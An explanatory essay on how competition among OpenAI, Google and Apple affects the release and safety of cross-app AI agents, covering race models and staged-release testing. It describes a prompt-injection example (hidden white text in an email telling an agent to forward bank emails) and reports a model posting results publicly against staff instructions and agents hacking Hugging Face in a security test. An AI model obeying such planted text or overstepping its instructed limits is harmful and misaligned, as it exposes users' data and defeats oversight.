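# How competition among OpenAI, Google and Apple shapes the release and safety of AI agents that work across apps

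## What agents that work across apps are and how they act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, such as sending a message, booking a table or buying a ticket, as well as answering questions. A cross-app agent follows a single instruction through several apps or websites, doing work that a person now does by reading in one window, copying into another and paying in a third. OpenAI, Google and Apple are competing to supply such an agent to ordinary users, and Meta and Anthropic are in the same market. At the end of 2026, OpenAI sells one called dots, Google offers one for free as Tasks in Gemini, and Apple offers Siri AI, an assistant that does some of this work. Much of the public argument about these products concerns race dynamics, in which each company becomes less cautious because it expects its rivals to do the same. How much a loss of caution would matter depends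 on what the agents can access and how they act.

Companies use the word "agent" loosely, and three older kinds of software resemble agents. A chatbot responds to text with text. It can explain the refund rules for a cancelled train, but the traveller still has to claim the refund. An automation script can act, but it only follows steps that someone set in advance, such as filing every email from the train company in one folder. It repeats those steps even in cases its author didn't anticipate. A traditional voice assistant matches a spoken phrase to a single command, such as setting an alarm for seven, and stops once it has carried out that command.

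An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps. It takes one step, checks the result, and uses it to choose the next, until the task is complete or it needs something from the user. This lets an agent handle cases that nobody planned for, but it also means that even its maker can't list beforehand everything it will do. One product can be both chatbot and agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, of which only the buying requires an agent.

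### One task from start to finish

Suppose a consultant in London has a meeting with a client in Manchester on Thursday afternoon and a train ticket for that day. On Tuesday the client emails to move the meeting to Friday at ten. The consultant tells her agent to deal with the change and let everyone know.

The agent begins by finding the email. For this it needs permission to read her mail, usually all of it, because it has to search before it can tell which message matters. The likely error here is a misreading. If the thread contains several proposed times, the agent may choose one that the client later withdrew.

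Next it opens her calendar, checks whether Friday morning is free, and moves the entry. That takes permission to both read and change events. If she keeps family appointments in a separate calendar that the agent cannot see, it may book over them.

The agent then goes to the train company's website, signs in to her account, compares Friday's departures and exchanges the ticket. It needs her login and a way to pay, and mistakes now cost money. It might pick a train that reaches Manchester at 9.55, or buy a new ticket without giving up the old one.

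Finally, the agent writes to the client and to two colleagues who were going to join her. To do this, it needs access to her contacts and permission to send messages in her name. It could message the wrong person with the same first name, or copy a remark about fees that she meant only for colleagues into its message. If it gives a colleague the wrong time and the colleague buys a ticket for that time, this is a third-party harm, which is damage an agent does to someone other than its user or its maker.

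An early error in such a chain carries through to the later steps. If the agent takes the wrong date from the email, the calendar, the ticket and the messages will all have that date, so the consultant won't see a mismatch when glancing at them. Longer chains are also more likely to fail. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a four-step task only about 81% of the time.

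Agents already do this kind of work. Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer tried a dot, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises the results. The dot turned down a radio request that clashed with Newton's schedule. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking through city websites and checking budget documents.

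Agents can also fail because someone attacks them, not only because they make mistakes. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that an agent will meet while working, such as in an email or web page, to make it follow someone other than its user. For example, the consultant's mailbox might also hold an email with a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward her latest bank emails to an outside address. She wouldn't see the line, but the agent's language model would process it together with her request, and it has no reliable way to tell which words are her instructions. It may treat the hidden line as part of its task. A customer review on the train company's website could hide the same kind of line. If an agent works within a single app, an attack can do only what that app allows, but with a cross-app agent, a sentence in an email can lead to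 a purchase in a browser.

One defence is the approval prompt, a request that the user confirm an action before the agent takes it. In the train task, the obvious places for one are before the agent pays and before it sends the messages. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The agent detected this, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. A prompt is more useful when it includes details the user can check, such as the date and price in "Friday, 07.15, £48 to change", than when it only says "Continue?" Each prompt also takes up some of the time the consultant hoped to save, so designers have a reason to use few of them.

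A sandbox, the other common defence, is a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, a published report on the product's tests, risks and safeguards, describes an early version in which the agent browsed the web on a remote machine and ran code in a terminal with limited network access. If a hostile page tricks such an agent into downloading a harmful program, the program runs on the remote machine and doesn't infect the consultant's laptop. The sandbox does much less to protect her bank emails, because she gave the agent access to her mailbox, and whatever it can read and send there is outside the sandbox.

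### Three ways of acting

An agent can act on an app through a connector, through actions that the app exposes to the operating system, or through the screen.

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in an app through structured requests, without using the app's screen. In the train task, the agent would ask the mail service for all messages from the client since Monday and get back a list with sender, date and text in separate fields. Because it does not use the screen, it cannot miss a button or misread a layout. OpenAI calls its connectors plugins, and Riley says they reach more than 4,000 apps. Two recent plugins cover Apple's iCloud services. MacStories reports that the calendar plugin can find, create and change events, and the mail plugin can search, read and send messages, once the user has set up a special password. Connectors also allow narrow permissions. For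 example, when a dot has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, its connections are read-only, so it can look at the calendar but cannot change it. However, a connector works only with an app that somebody has built it for, and it performs only the functions its builder included.

Apple's App Intents work on a similar principle but run through the operating system. An app's developer describes in code which actions the app can perform and what kinds of items it holds. A train company's app might declare an action for changing a booking, with slots for the ticket and the new date. Siri AI would fill the slots from the user's request, and the app would make the change. Siri could previously do this only in a few fixed areas, such as calendars and reminders. With iOS 27.3, the coming version of the iPhone's software, almost any app can define its own actions, up to about 40 per app,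 according to TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), a written summary of a podcast discussion. Destructive actions always bring up an approval prompt. Developers can also combine several actions under one instruction, and Siri can pass the result from one app to the next, as AiSeek's *iOS 27.3 Developer Preview Opens Siri AI Integration to Third-Party Apps* (2026) explains. For example, Siri could take the new date from an email and pass it to the train app.

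Where neither route exists, an agent can fall back on computer use, which means reading a device's screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* describes a model that receives a screenshot, reasons about it together with earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. The model repeats this until it has finished or needs the user. It hands control to the user for sensitive steps such as entering login details. Computer use is attractive because it works on almost anything a person can operate, including a train company's website that offers no connector.

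The drawback of computer use is lower reliability. In early 2025, OpenAI's model completed 38.1 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs on a computer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still fail when a pop-up covers a button or a date picker opens on the wrong month. Computer use also exposes the agent to whatever is on the screen, including adverts and strangers' comments, and any of it may contain a prompt injection.

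The screen may belong to a computer in the cloud or to the user's own machine. Each dot has a cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time to watch the work. MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026) notes that this computer includes a web browser. OpenAI introduced computer use on the user's own Mac in April 2026 through Codex, its coding app. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes Codex working in several Mac apps at once in the background, with its own cursors. A later update let users send Codex jobs from a phone while the Mac was locked. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Lets Codex Drive Mac Apps While Locked*, this requires the user to let Codex record the screen and control other apps, and to approve each new app, with the option of approving it permanently.

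| Way of acting | Reliability | Reach | Main risk | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | High, because requests and replies have a fixed form | Apps for which someone has built a connector | Wide access to stored data, such as a whole mailbox | The company behind the app; the user |
| App Intents | High for the actions that an app declares | Apps on Apple devices whose developers take part | Text from one app can set off an action in another | The app's developer; Apple; the user |
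| Computer use in the cloud | Lower, and sensitive to changes in layout | Most websites | Hostile pages; logins in use on a remote machine | The website; the user |
| Computer use on the user's device | Lower, and sensitive to changes in layout | Nearly every app and website that the user can open | The agent sees the screen and acts under the user's own logins | The owner of the operating system; the website; the user |

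Some companies already use their power to block agents. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that Amazon has stopped Muse, Meta's agent, from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting AI agents on its platform. Running on a cloud computer frees an agent from the platform owner, the company that controls an operating system or app store on which others' agents depend, but it does not help against a website that refuses agents. An agent on the user's own Mac is harder for a website to tell from a person because it works from the user's own browser and logins. However, it needs permissions that Apple controls, and Apple has added warnings about such permissions to a test version of its next Mac software.

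Most agents mix these methods. For the consultant, a dot would probably use connectors for the mail and calendar, and computer use to book the train, so it would use the least reliable method for the only step that involves a payment.

### What OpenAI, Google and Apple each bring

ChatGPT gives OpenAI many users. It was among the five most popular free apps in Apple's App Store on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026). But OpenAI has no major operating system or widely used email or calendar service, so its agent must work through other companies' products. It uses connectors where those companies allow them and otherwise operates the products through the screen. This explains much of the design of dots, which run in the cloud and which owners can reach through ChatGPT, the workplace messaging services Slack and Teams, and now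 ordinary text messages.

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for subscribers to two of its more expensive plans, ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium. This is a staged release, in which a company starts with a small group and widens access as it finds and fixes problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". OpenAI advertises dots for uses ranging from scheduling meetings and travel to debugging software. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that Altman compared the work people could delegate to a dot with what they would give "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff".

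A dot starts with access only to its own Linux computer and asks for more when a task needs it. The reviewer at MacStories found these requests natural and not annoying. The dot can also work on the owner's Mac if the owner agrees and keeps the ChatGPT app open there. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check, which OpenAI calls auto-review. The same reviewer uses a dot more and more, but found that scheduled tasks failed too often, sometimes for unclear reasons. A dot that failed to start would inconvenience the consultant, but it would be worse if the dot changed the ticket and then stopped before telling anyone.

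Google already owns most of what an agent needs to work across apps, including Android, the Chrome browser, Gmail, Google Calendar and a payments business. If the consultant uses Google's services, Google already has her email, calendar and payment card, and the train company is the only other company involved. Google therefore depends less than OpenAI on other firms' permission. Because it owns Android, it also sets the terms on which rival agents run there.

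Google's agent began in May as Gemini Spark, a feature for paying subscribers, and became Tasks in Gemini in October. Since 17 November it has been free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Google is introducing the newest features in the United States first (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Tasks can now make purchases, schedule appointments and telephone businesses. Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who wrote the announcement, asked Tasks to get a minivan serviced when the engine light came on. It called two nearby dealerships and found a time that fitted his Google Calendar. Calling lets the agent deal with businesses that have neither a connector nor a usable booking page. Gemini discloses on the call that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

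Users can set a budget for purchases, and Gemini needs their approval before it gives out payment details or private account information. Receipts go to Google Wallet. Two days after Tasks became free, Gemini also gained the ability to control Apple's Macs, which ChatGPT and Muse could already do.

Apple makes the iPhone and the Mac, so it can decide what any app on those devices may access and do. Siri comes with the device, so Apple doesn't need to persuade anyone to install an agent. Apple's weakness is its AI models, and those behind Siri are based on Google's Gemini under an agreement the two companies announced in January 2026. Google is therefore both a supplier to Apple and a competitor.

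Apple announced Siri AI in June and released it to users in the autumn. It answers questions from the web and finds relevant information in a user's messages, emails and photos, according to the press release reproduced in 01net.it's *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*. The wider powers that App Intents give it are so far available only to developers. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that developers have been able to test custom actions and multi-step skills internally since 3 November, but cannot submit apps with these features to the App Store until spring. Siri AI is also due to get greater control over Apple's own apps in spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

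So Siri AI could find the client's email for the consultant today. It could not change her ticket unless the train company had built that action into its app, and even then she would have to wait for the app's release. The iOS 27.3 version will be able to book a car or a restaurant through such apps. The Straits Times notes that it still won't be able to carry out a complex task across several apps in the background with little further instruction.

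Apple intends to close that gap. In November it advertised for a manager to lead work on an assistant that would browse the web, control apps and write code, and it referred in the advertisement to "general-purpose computer-use agents". The work is at an early stage, and Apple has considered introducing the service at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

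## The view that competition makes companies release agents too early

If Apple keeps to its earliest date, OpenAI and Google will have had cross-app agents on the market for more than a year before Apple has a comparable one. Many researchers, including some who have left the leading AI companies, think that gaps like this push companies to release AI systems before testing them enough. Their reasons are that the first agent to win a large following gains lasting advantages, that testing takes time, that much of the harm from a faulty agent falls on people other than its maker, and that no company can count on its rivals to wait.

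Agents are slow to test because they can meet so many situations. A dot can reach more than 4,000 apps, which makes about eight million possible pairs. A fault, such as an email in one app setting off a payment in another, may appear in only a few of those pairs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up by investing in safety tests. A company that counts only its own losses leaves out harm to others, such as the colleague who buys a ticket for the wrong time because of the consultant's agent. She did not choose that agent and pays nothing to its maker.

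*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, argues that when one company announces a new capability, its rivals come under pressure to respond with their own releases, often by cutting planned safety evaluations short. Every company then puts less into safety than it would like, and none gains an advantage, because all have made the same cut.

### Who holds this view

Some of the best-known supporters of this view have worked at AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned the following month. According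 to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Coxon said it was still unclear whether anyone would learn to control such systems in time "if we keep racing".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the article that quotes him, describes executives and researchers who doubt that they can safely slow the race by themselves and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, applies the same reasoning to countries but concludes that the United States cannot pause because China won't.

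Most of these statements are about the development of ever more powerful models and the fear of losing control of them, not about everyday errors such as an agent exchanging a train ticket for the wrong one. Benton's main example is an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, but those agents were taking a security test, not working for customers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has spoken more directly about agents as products. In 2025, he told an audience at Davos that companies were pouring resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026). In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded researchers to quit.

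Former staff can report what they saw, but none of these statements measures how much a rival's launch has reduced testing. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the size of the disaster, though, so it can apply to an ordinary product too.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies have each built an agent and must decide whether to release it now or finish testing first. The figures are illustrative and stand for profit in any unit. If both wait, they share the market and each earns 50. If only one releases early, it earns 70 and the other earns 30. If both release early, each again earns 50. Releasing early also costs a company 10, in refunds and repairs for example, and costs third parties 20. The table gives one company's profit after its own costs.

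| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 30 |
| Company releases early | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. It earns 60 instead of 50 if the rival waits, and 40 instead of 30 if the rival also releases early. Both therefore release early and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. Third parties also lose 20 from each agent, or 40 in total.

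This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the argument that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, has this structure, and then disputes it. The paper accepts that racing sacrifices some safety, but argues that racing does not serve the racer's own interest, partly because the potential gains are smaller than they look and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

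In the two-company game, releasing early brings a company 20 of extra business whether its rival releases early or waits, so the company does better by waiting if its own cost of early release exceeds 20. At a cost of 25, a company whose rival waits earns 45 by releasing early and 50 by waiting, and a company whose rival releases early earns 25 by releasing early and 30 by waiting. Both companies therefore wait, even without an agreement or any concern for others.

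That comparison leaves out the 20 that falls on third parties. If each company had to pay for it, early release would cost each of them 30 and both would wait, which is why liability law matters to this dispute. The size of the head start matters just as much. If a lone early releaser took only 55, because customers moved freely between agents, it would earn 45 after costs and would do better to wait if its rival also waited.

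### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the game, companies can only wait or release, whereas in the best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), they choose how careful to be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

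A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds losing. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The capability range, m, determines how much skipping precautions helps a team win. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If m is large, differences in skill usually outweigh that bonus, but if m is close to 0, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

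In the simplest version, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a rival's AI would also have worked with probability s and would then have left the team worse off by e. So the gain is d × s × e/m. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d, which costs it d/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

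s = m/(ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When m and enmity (e) both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 if there are two teams and 1/3 if there are three. The chance of disaster therefore rises from one half to two thirds when a third team joins. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less to lose by being careless if it does win. With two teams, lowering e from 1 to 1/2 leads both to choose complete safety.

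Less intuitively, disaster is least likely in this model when teams don't know any team's capability, even their own. With two teams and the same values of m and e, the chance of disaster is then 1/2. It is 2/3 when each team knows only its own capability, and also 2/3 when both teams know both capabilities. In that last case, the leading team needs only to stay ahead of the second, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. Two teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, which gives an average safety level of 1/3. At these values, giving the teams information raises the chance of disaster exactly as much as adding another team does.

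### Later models and an experiment

More recent work also models a conflict between speed and safety, but changes what companies choose and what they can observe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide limited resources between the two. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to lose more than they gain from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies the same logic to a model where each side fears that the other will move first. Both suffer the catastrophe whoever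 causes it, so the harm cancels out when either side compares moving now with moving later.

Companies in these models move fast both because they want to win and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months when racing, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. When Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, the contest accounts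 for 65% and 44% of the gap, respectively.

These percentages illustrate a scenario and do not estimate what real companies would do. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into research, which means the model partly assumes the racing it is meant to explain. Separating the shared danger from the contest is still useful for thinking about assistants. A faulty booking agent does not threaten every company in the industry, so much of the shared danger is absent, but companies still compete for customers.

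Shared danger can also restrain companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up. In between, either can happen. The threshold of 20 in the two-company game is another form of this result. Firms hold back when they would suffer enough themselves, so minor failures are a poor deterrent, even if a great many people experience them.

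Fudenberg and Koh also differ from *Racing to the precipice* on the effect of information. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Their firms keep reacting to each other, and the prospect of a quick response discourages cheating. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose only once, so they can use knowledge about rivals only to judge how much caution they can give up. On this point, Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the market for assistants, where companies watch each other's products and respond within weeks or months. But a company can more easily see when a rival launches than which tests the rival skipped.

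There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

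The results did not support either of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead, but that effect was weaker and depended on what the player had done in the previous round.

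This fits the claim that fear of falling behind leads to carelessness, but the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed, and every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The payoffs favoured unsafe play in any case. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, reports that two safe players earned 1.0 each per round and two unsafe players earned 2.0 each. Unlike the companies in the two-company game, these players earned more in each round when both were unsafe, and their only penalty was the risk of a later setback.

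### How far the models fit assistants

*Racing to the precipice* assumes a single prize and a disaster that everyone shares. Neither assumption fits the market for assistants well. In the paper, the winner builds the first transformative AI and the race ends. OpenAI, Google and Apple will release new versions for years, and several of them can make money at once, so losing a round is less than total defeat. Google also supplies the models behind Siri AI, so Apple's success would not be a pure loss for Google. In the model's terms, e is well below 1. Three teams with m = 1 choose complete safety once e falls to a third.

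Companies can also restrain each other when they compete repeatedly. Suppose the two companies in the earlier game play it again and again, and each responds to an early release by releasing early in every later round. The company that releases early first earns 60 instead of 50 in that round, then 40 instead of 50 in every later one. If it values each round more than half as much as the one before, it does better to wait. This works only if companies can tell when a rival has cut its testing short and customers remain willing to switch agents. If customers stay for good with the first agent they adopt, the opening round decides nearly everything, and it is fair to describe the competition as a contest for a single prize.

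Most assistant failures are local: a wrong booking hurts one user and perhaps a few other people, and the company responsible stays in business. A careless company therefore risks less than in *Racing to the precipice*, where a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. But local failures also add a penalty for carelessness, because customers can blame a particular company and leave. Suppose that, in the two-company game, failures drive customers worth 12 from a lone early releaser to the rival that waited. The early releaser ends with 48, less than the 50 it would have had by waiting, and the rival ends with 42, more than the 40 it would have had by releasing early too. Waiting is then the better choice whatever the other company does, as long as the customers who leave are worth more than 10. This requires customers to notice the failures and know which agent is safer.

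*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues, in general terms, that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can change the result, and that researchers need to establish its effects in each setting. Some agent failures also affect more people than a wrong booking does. A prompt injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on millions, and an attacker can send it to all of them in the same week.

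### The commercial pressures

The strength of the pressure depends on what a company gains by having many users early. One possible gain is the personal information an agent accumulates. After a year, the consultant's agent would know which clients she always travels to see and which trains she avoids, and it would already have permission to use her mail, calendar and card. With a new agent, she would have to grant each permission and correct the same mistakes again. Economists call such burdens switching costs. OpenAI is adding another with "Sign in with ChatGPT". *AI Agents at the App Store Gates* (Parekh, 2026) explains that this feature lets people use their ChatGPT identity and existing AI allowance in other companies' apps. The feature started with 16 partners.

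Switching agents may be easier than it looks. The consultant's mail and calendar provider stores her emails and appointments, and a new agent with access to them could work out much of the same information about her. She would lose only the old agent's record of her corrections and preferences. Stored data therefore favours Google and Apple, which already hold much of it, over a newcomer whose only advantage is releasing an agent first.

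Recent assistant launches give little support to the idea that the first company to release wins. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in 2025 and Google introduced Gemini Spark in May 2026, but Meta's Muse, released in September, was the breakout success. Siegler writes in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026) that Spark was not "breaking through in the same way" and credits Muse's progress to its quality and to the billions of people who use Meta's other products. Siegler reports in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after launch. Sora, OpenAI's video app, had held first place for only a few days. By 19 November, Muse was second among free apps, behind TikTok.

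Muse's continued popularity supports the race argument better, because that argument is about the first agent that many people use, not the first on sale. But two months is too short to show a lasting advantage, and App Store rankings reflect how many people download an app more than how many still rely on it. Features also give a company little protection from rivals, who can match them, as Google did with control of Macs.

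Being preinstalled on a device may be worth more to an agent than launching early. Siegler agrees with a fellow commentator that Apple is a serious contender because Siri AI is on its devices, even though the assistant is less capable than Muse or dots. Apple therefore has less need to hurry. OpenAI has less time, because it needs people to be used to its agent before Apple puts a better one on every iPhone. ChatGPT already has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Parekh reports that OpenAI is also developing a smartphone with its own operating system.

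Transactions could bring in more money than subscriptions. An agent that chooses the hotel or the train can charge the seller a commission, much as app stores take a share of in-app spending. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, says that more than $100 billion a year passes through its platform alone. For now, these commissions are mostly a hope. Parekh notes that OpenAI announced no system for billing or sharing revenue when it launched dots, and Chesky found that booking an Airbnb through Muse or through Instinct, a start-up's assistant, did not work very well. A company that wants commissions also needs people to trust its agent with money. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) argues that assistants will succeed only if they prove safe for users and helpful for businesses.

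Investors also put pressure on companies. When Bloomberg News reported that Apple was advertising for staff to build an agent, Meta's shares fell by nearly 2% in late trading and Anthropic's by more than 3%, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic had recently widened user testing of its own agent, Duet. Investors evidently think that one company's agent can take business from another's, even when the agent is at least a year away. The falls are weak evidence for anything more, because they were small and happened in a single evening's trading. They also don't show whether investors would rather see a rival respond quickly or carefully.

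OpenAI does not yet answer to stock market investors. In September it decided to delay its listing, while Sam Altman joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for slower AI development, as reported in NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI launched dots less than three weeks later. Altman may have seen no conflict, since the call concerned the development of powerful AI and dots are a product for subscribers. But if the company's caution about powerful AI delayed the launch at all, it did not delay it for long.

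Even Apple, which has the least to lose by waiting, is under pressure to hurry. Its new chief executive, John Ternus, has been pushing Craig Federighi, the head of software, to move faster and be bolder with AI, and The Straits Times describes an agent as key to that effort. Apple job advertisements call for strong permission controls, sandboxing and transparency in any agent that can use a person's credentials.

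## The view that staged release and customer trust make agents safer

The companies that build agents dispute that releasing them early is careless. OpenAI argues that it learns how to make AI systems safe by releasing them gradually and studying what happens, a practice it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that if powerful AI were going to arrive in one sudden jump, developers could only prepare for that moment and treat each weaker system with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and it also gives society time to adapt.

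OpenAI cites GPT-2, a language model it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse, as an example of the older attitude. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees. He argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If so, iterative release is compatible with a much slower pace than OpenAI's current one.

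*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's most detailed recent evidence. Staff were trying out a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case they told it to post its results only to Slack, but it also posted them on a public website because its benchmark instructions said to. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later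 it had seen no serious repeat.

Google also widened access to its agent in stages, starting with paying subscribers. Apple puts more weight on what its customers expect. In a job advertisement for a manager to lead work on an agent, quoted by The Straits Times, Apple promises that the agent will work "privately and with the polish people expect from Apple". The advertisement is poor evidence about a product that doesn't exist yet, but it shows that Apple regards privacy as part of what people pay for.

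These positions rest on two separate arguments. The first is that some failures appear only in real use, so a company should find them early, while few people have the agent and little is at stake. The second is that people leave agents they consider unsafe, so competition rewards care. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make a general case for competition in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, writing that it "drives progress, gives people choice". Either argument could hold without the other, since a company might learn a lot from failures that harm its users without losing them as customers, or lose many customers over a failure that its early release did not reveal.

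### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose an agent has a fault that occurs once in every 100,000 tasks, such as sending a private document to the wrong person. If the company runs 10,000 test tasks before release, it has only about a 9.5% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.99999^10,000). Over a million tasks after release, the fault would affect users ten times on average.

If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, the company can exclude only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. An agent with that failure rate would still pass all 10,000 tests about 5% of the time, and it would fail about 300 times in a million tasks. To exclude rates above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

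Staged release reduces this problem. Suppose the company first admits 10,000 people, who each give the agent ten tasks a week. The fault then has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week and a 95% chance of appearing by the end of the third, by which time the company should expect three failures. If it admitted ten million people at once, it should expect 1,000 failures in the first week. This is a good argument for starting small, provided the company notices the early failures and acts on them before it admits more people.

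The calculation treats failures as random, but prompt injections are deliberate attacks. Attackers have little reason to write hidden instructions for an agent with 10,000 users and far more reason once it has 10 million. A first stage with few problems is therefore weak evidence that an agent will withstand later attacks.

Companies can also find some failures without exposing customers to them. OpenAI's long-running model failed while its own staff were using it, so that episode supports limited, monitored use more than early sale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers replay past conversations with a new model and observe how it responds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of this method on GPT-5.4. For kinds of unwanted behaviour that became at least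 1.5 times more or less frequent after release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

This weakens the claim that only release reveals how a model will behave. However, the method needs records of real use, which a company gets from earlier releases. A conversation is also easier to replay than a task that depends on a live website, where the train tickets on sale change by the minute.

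### Whether early release is limited and its harm reversible

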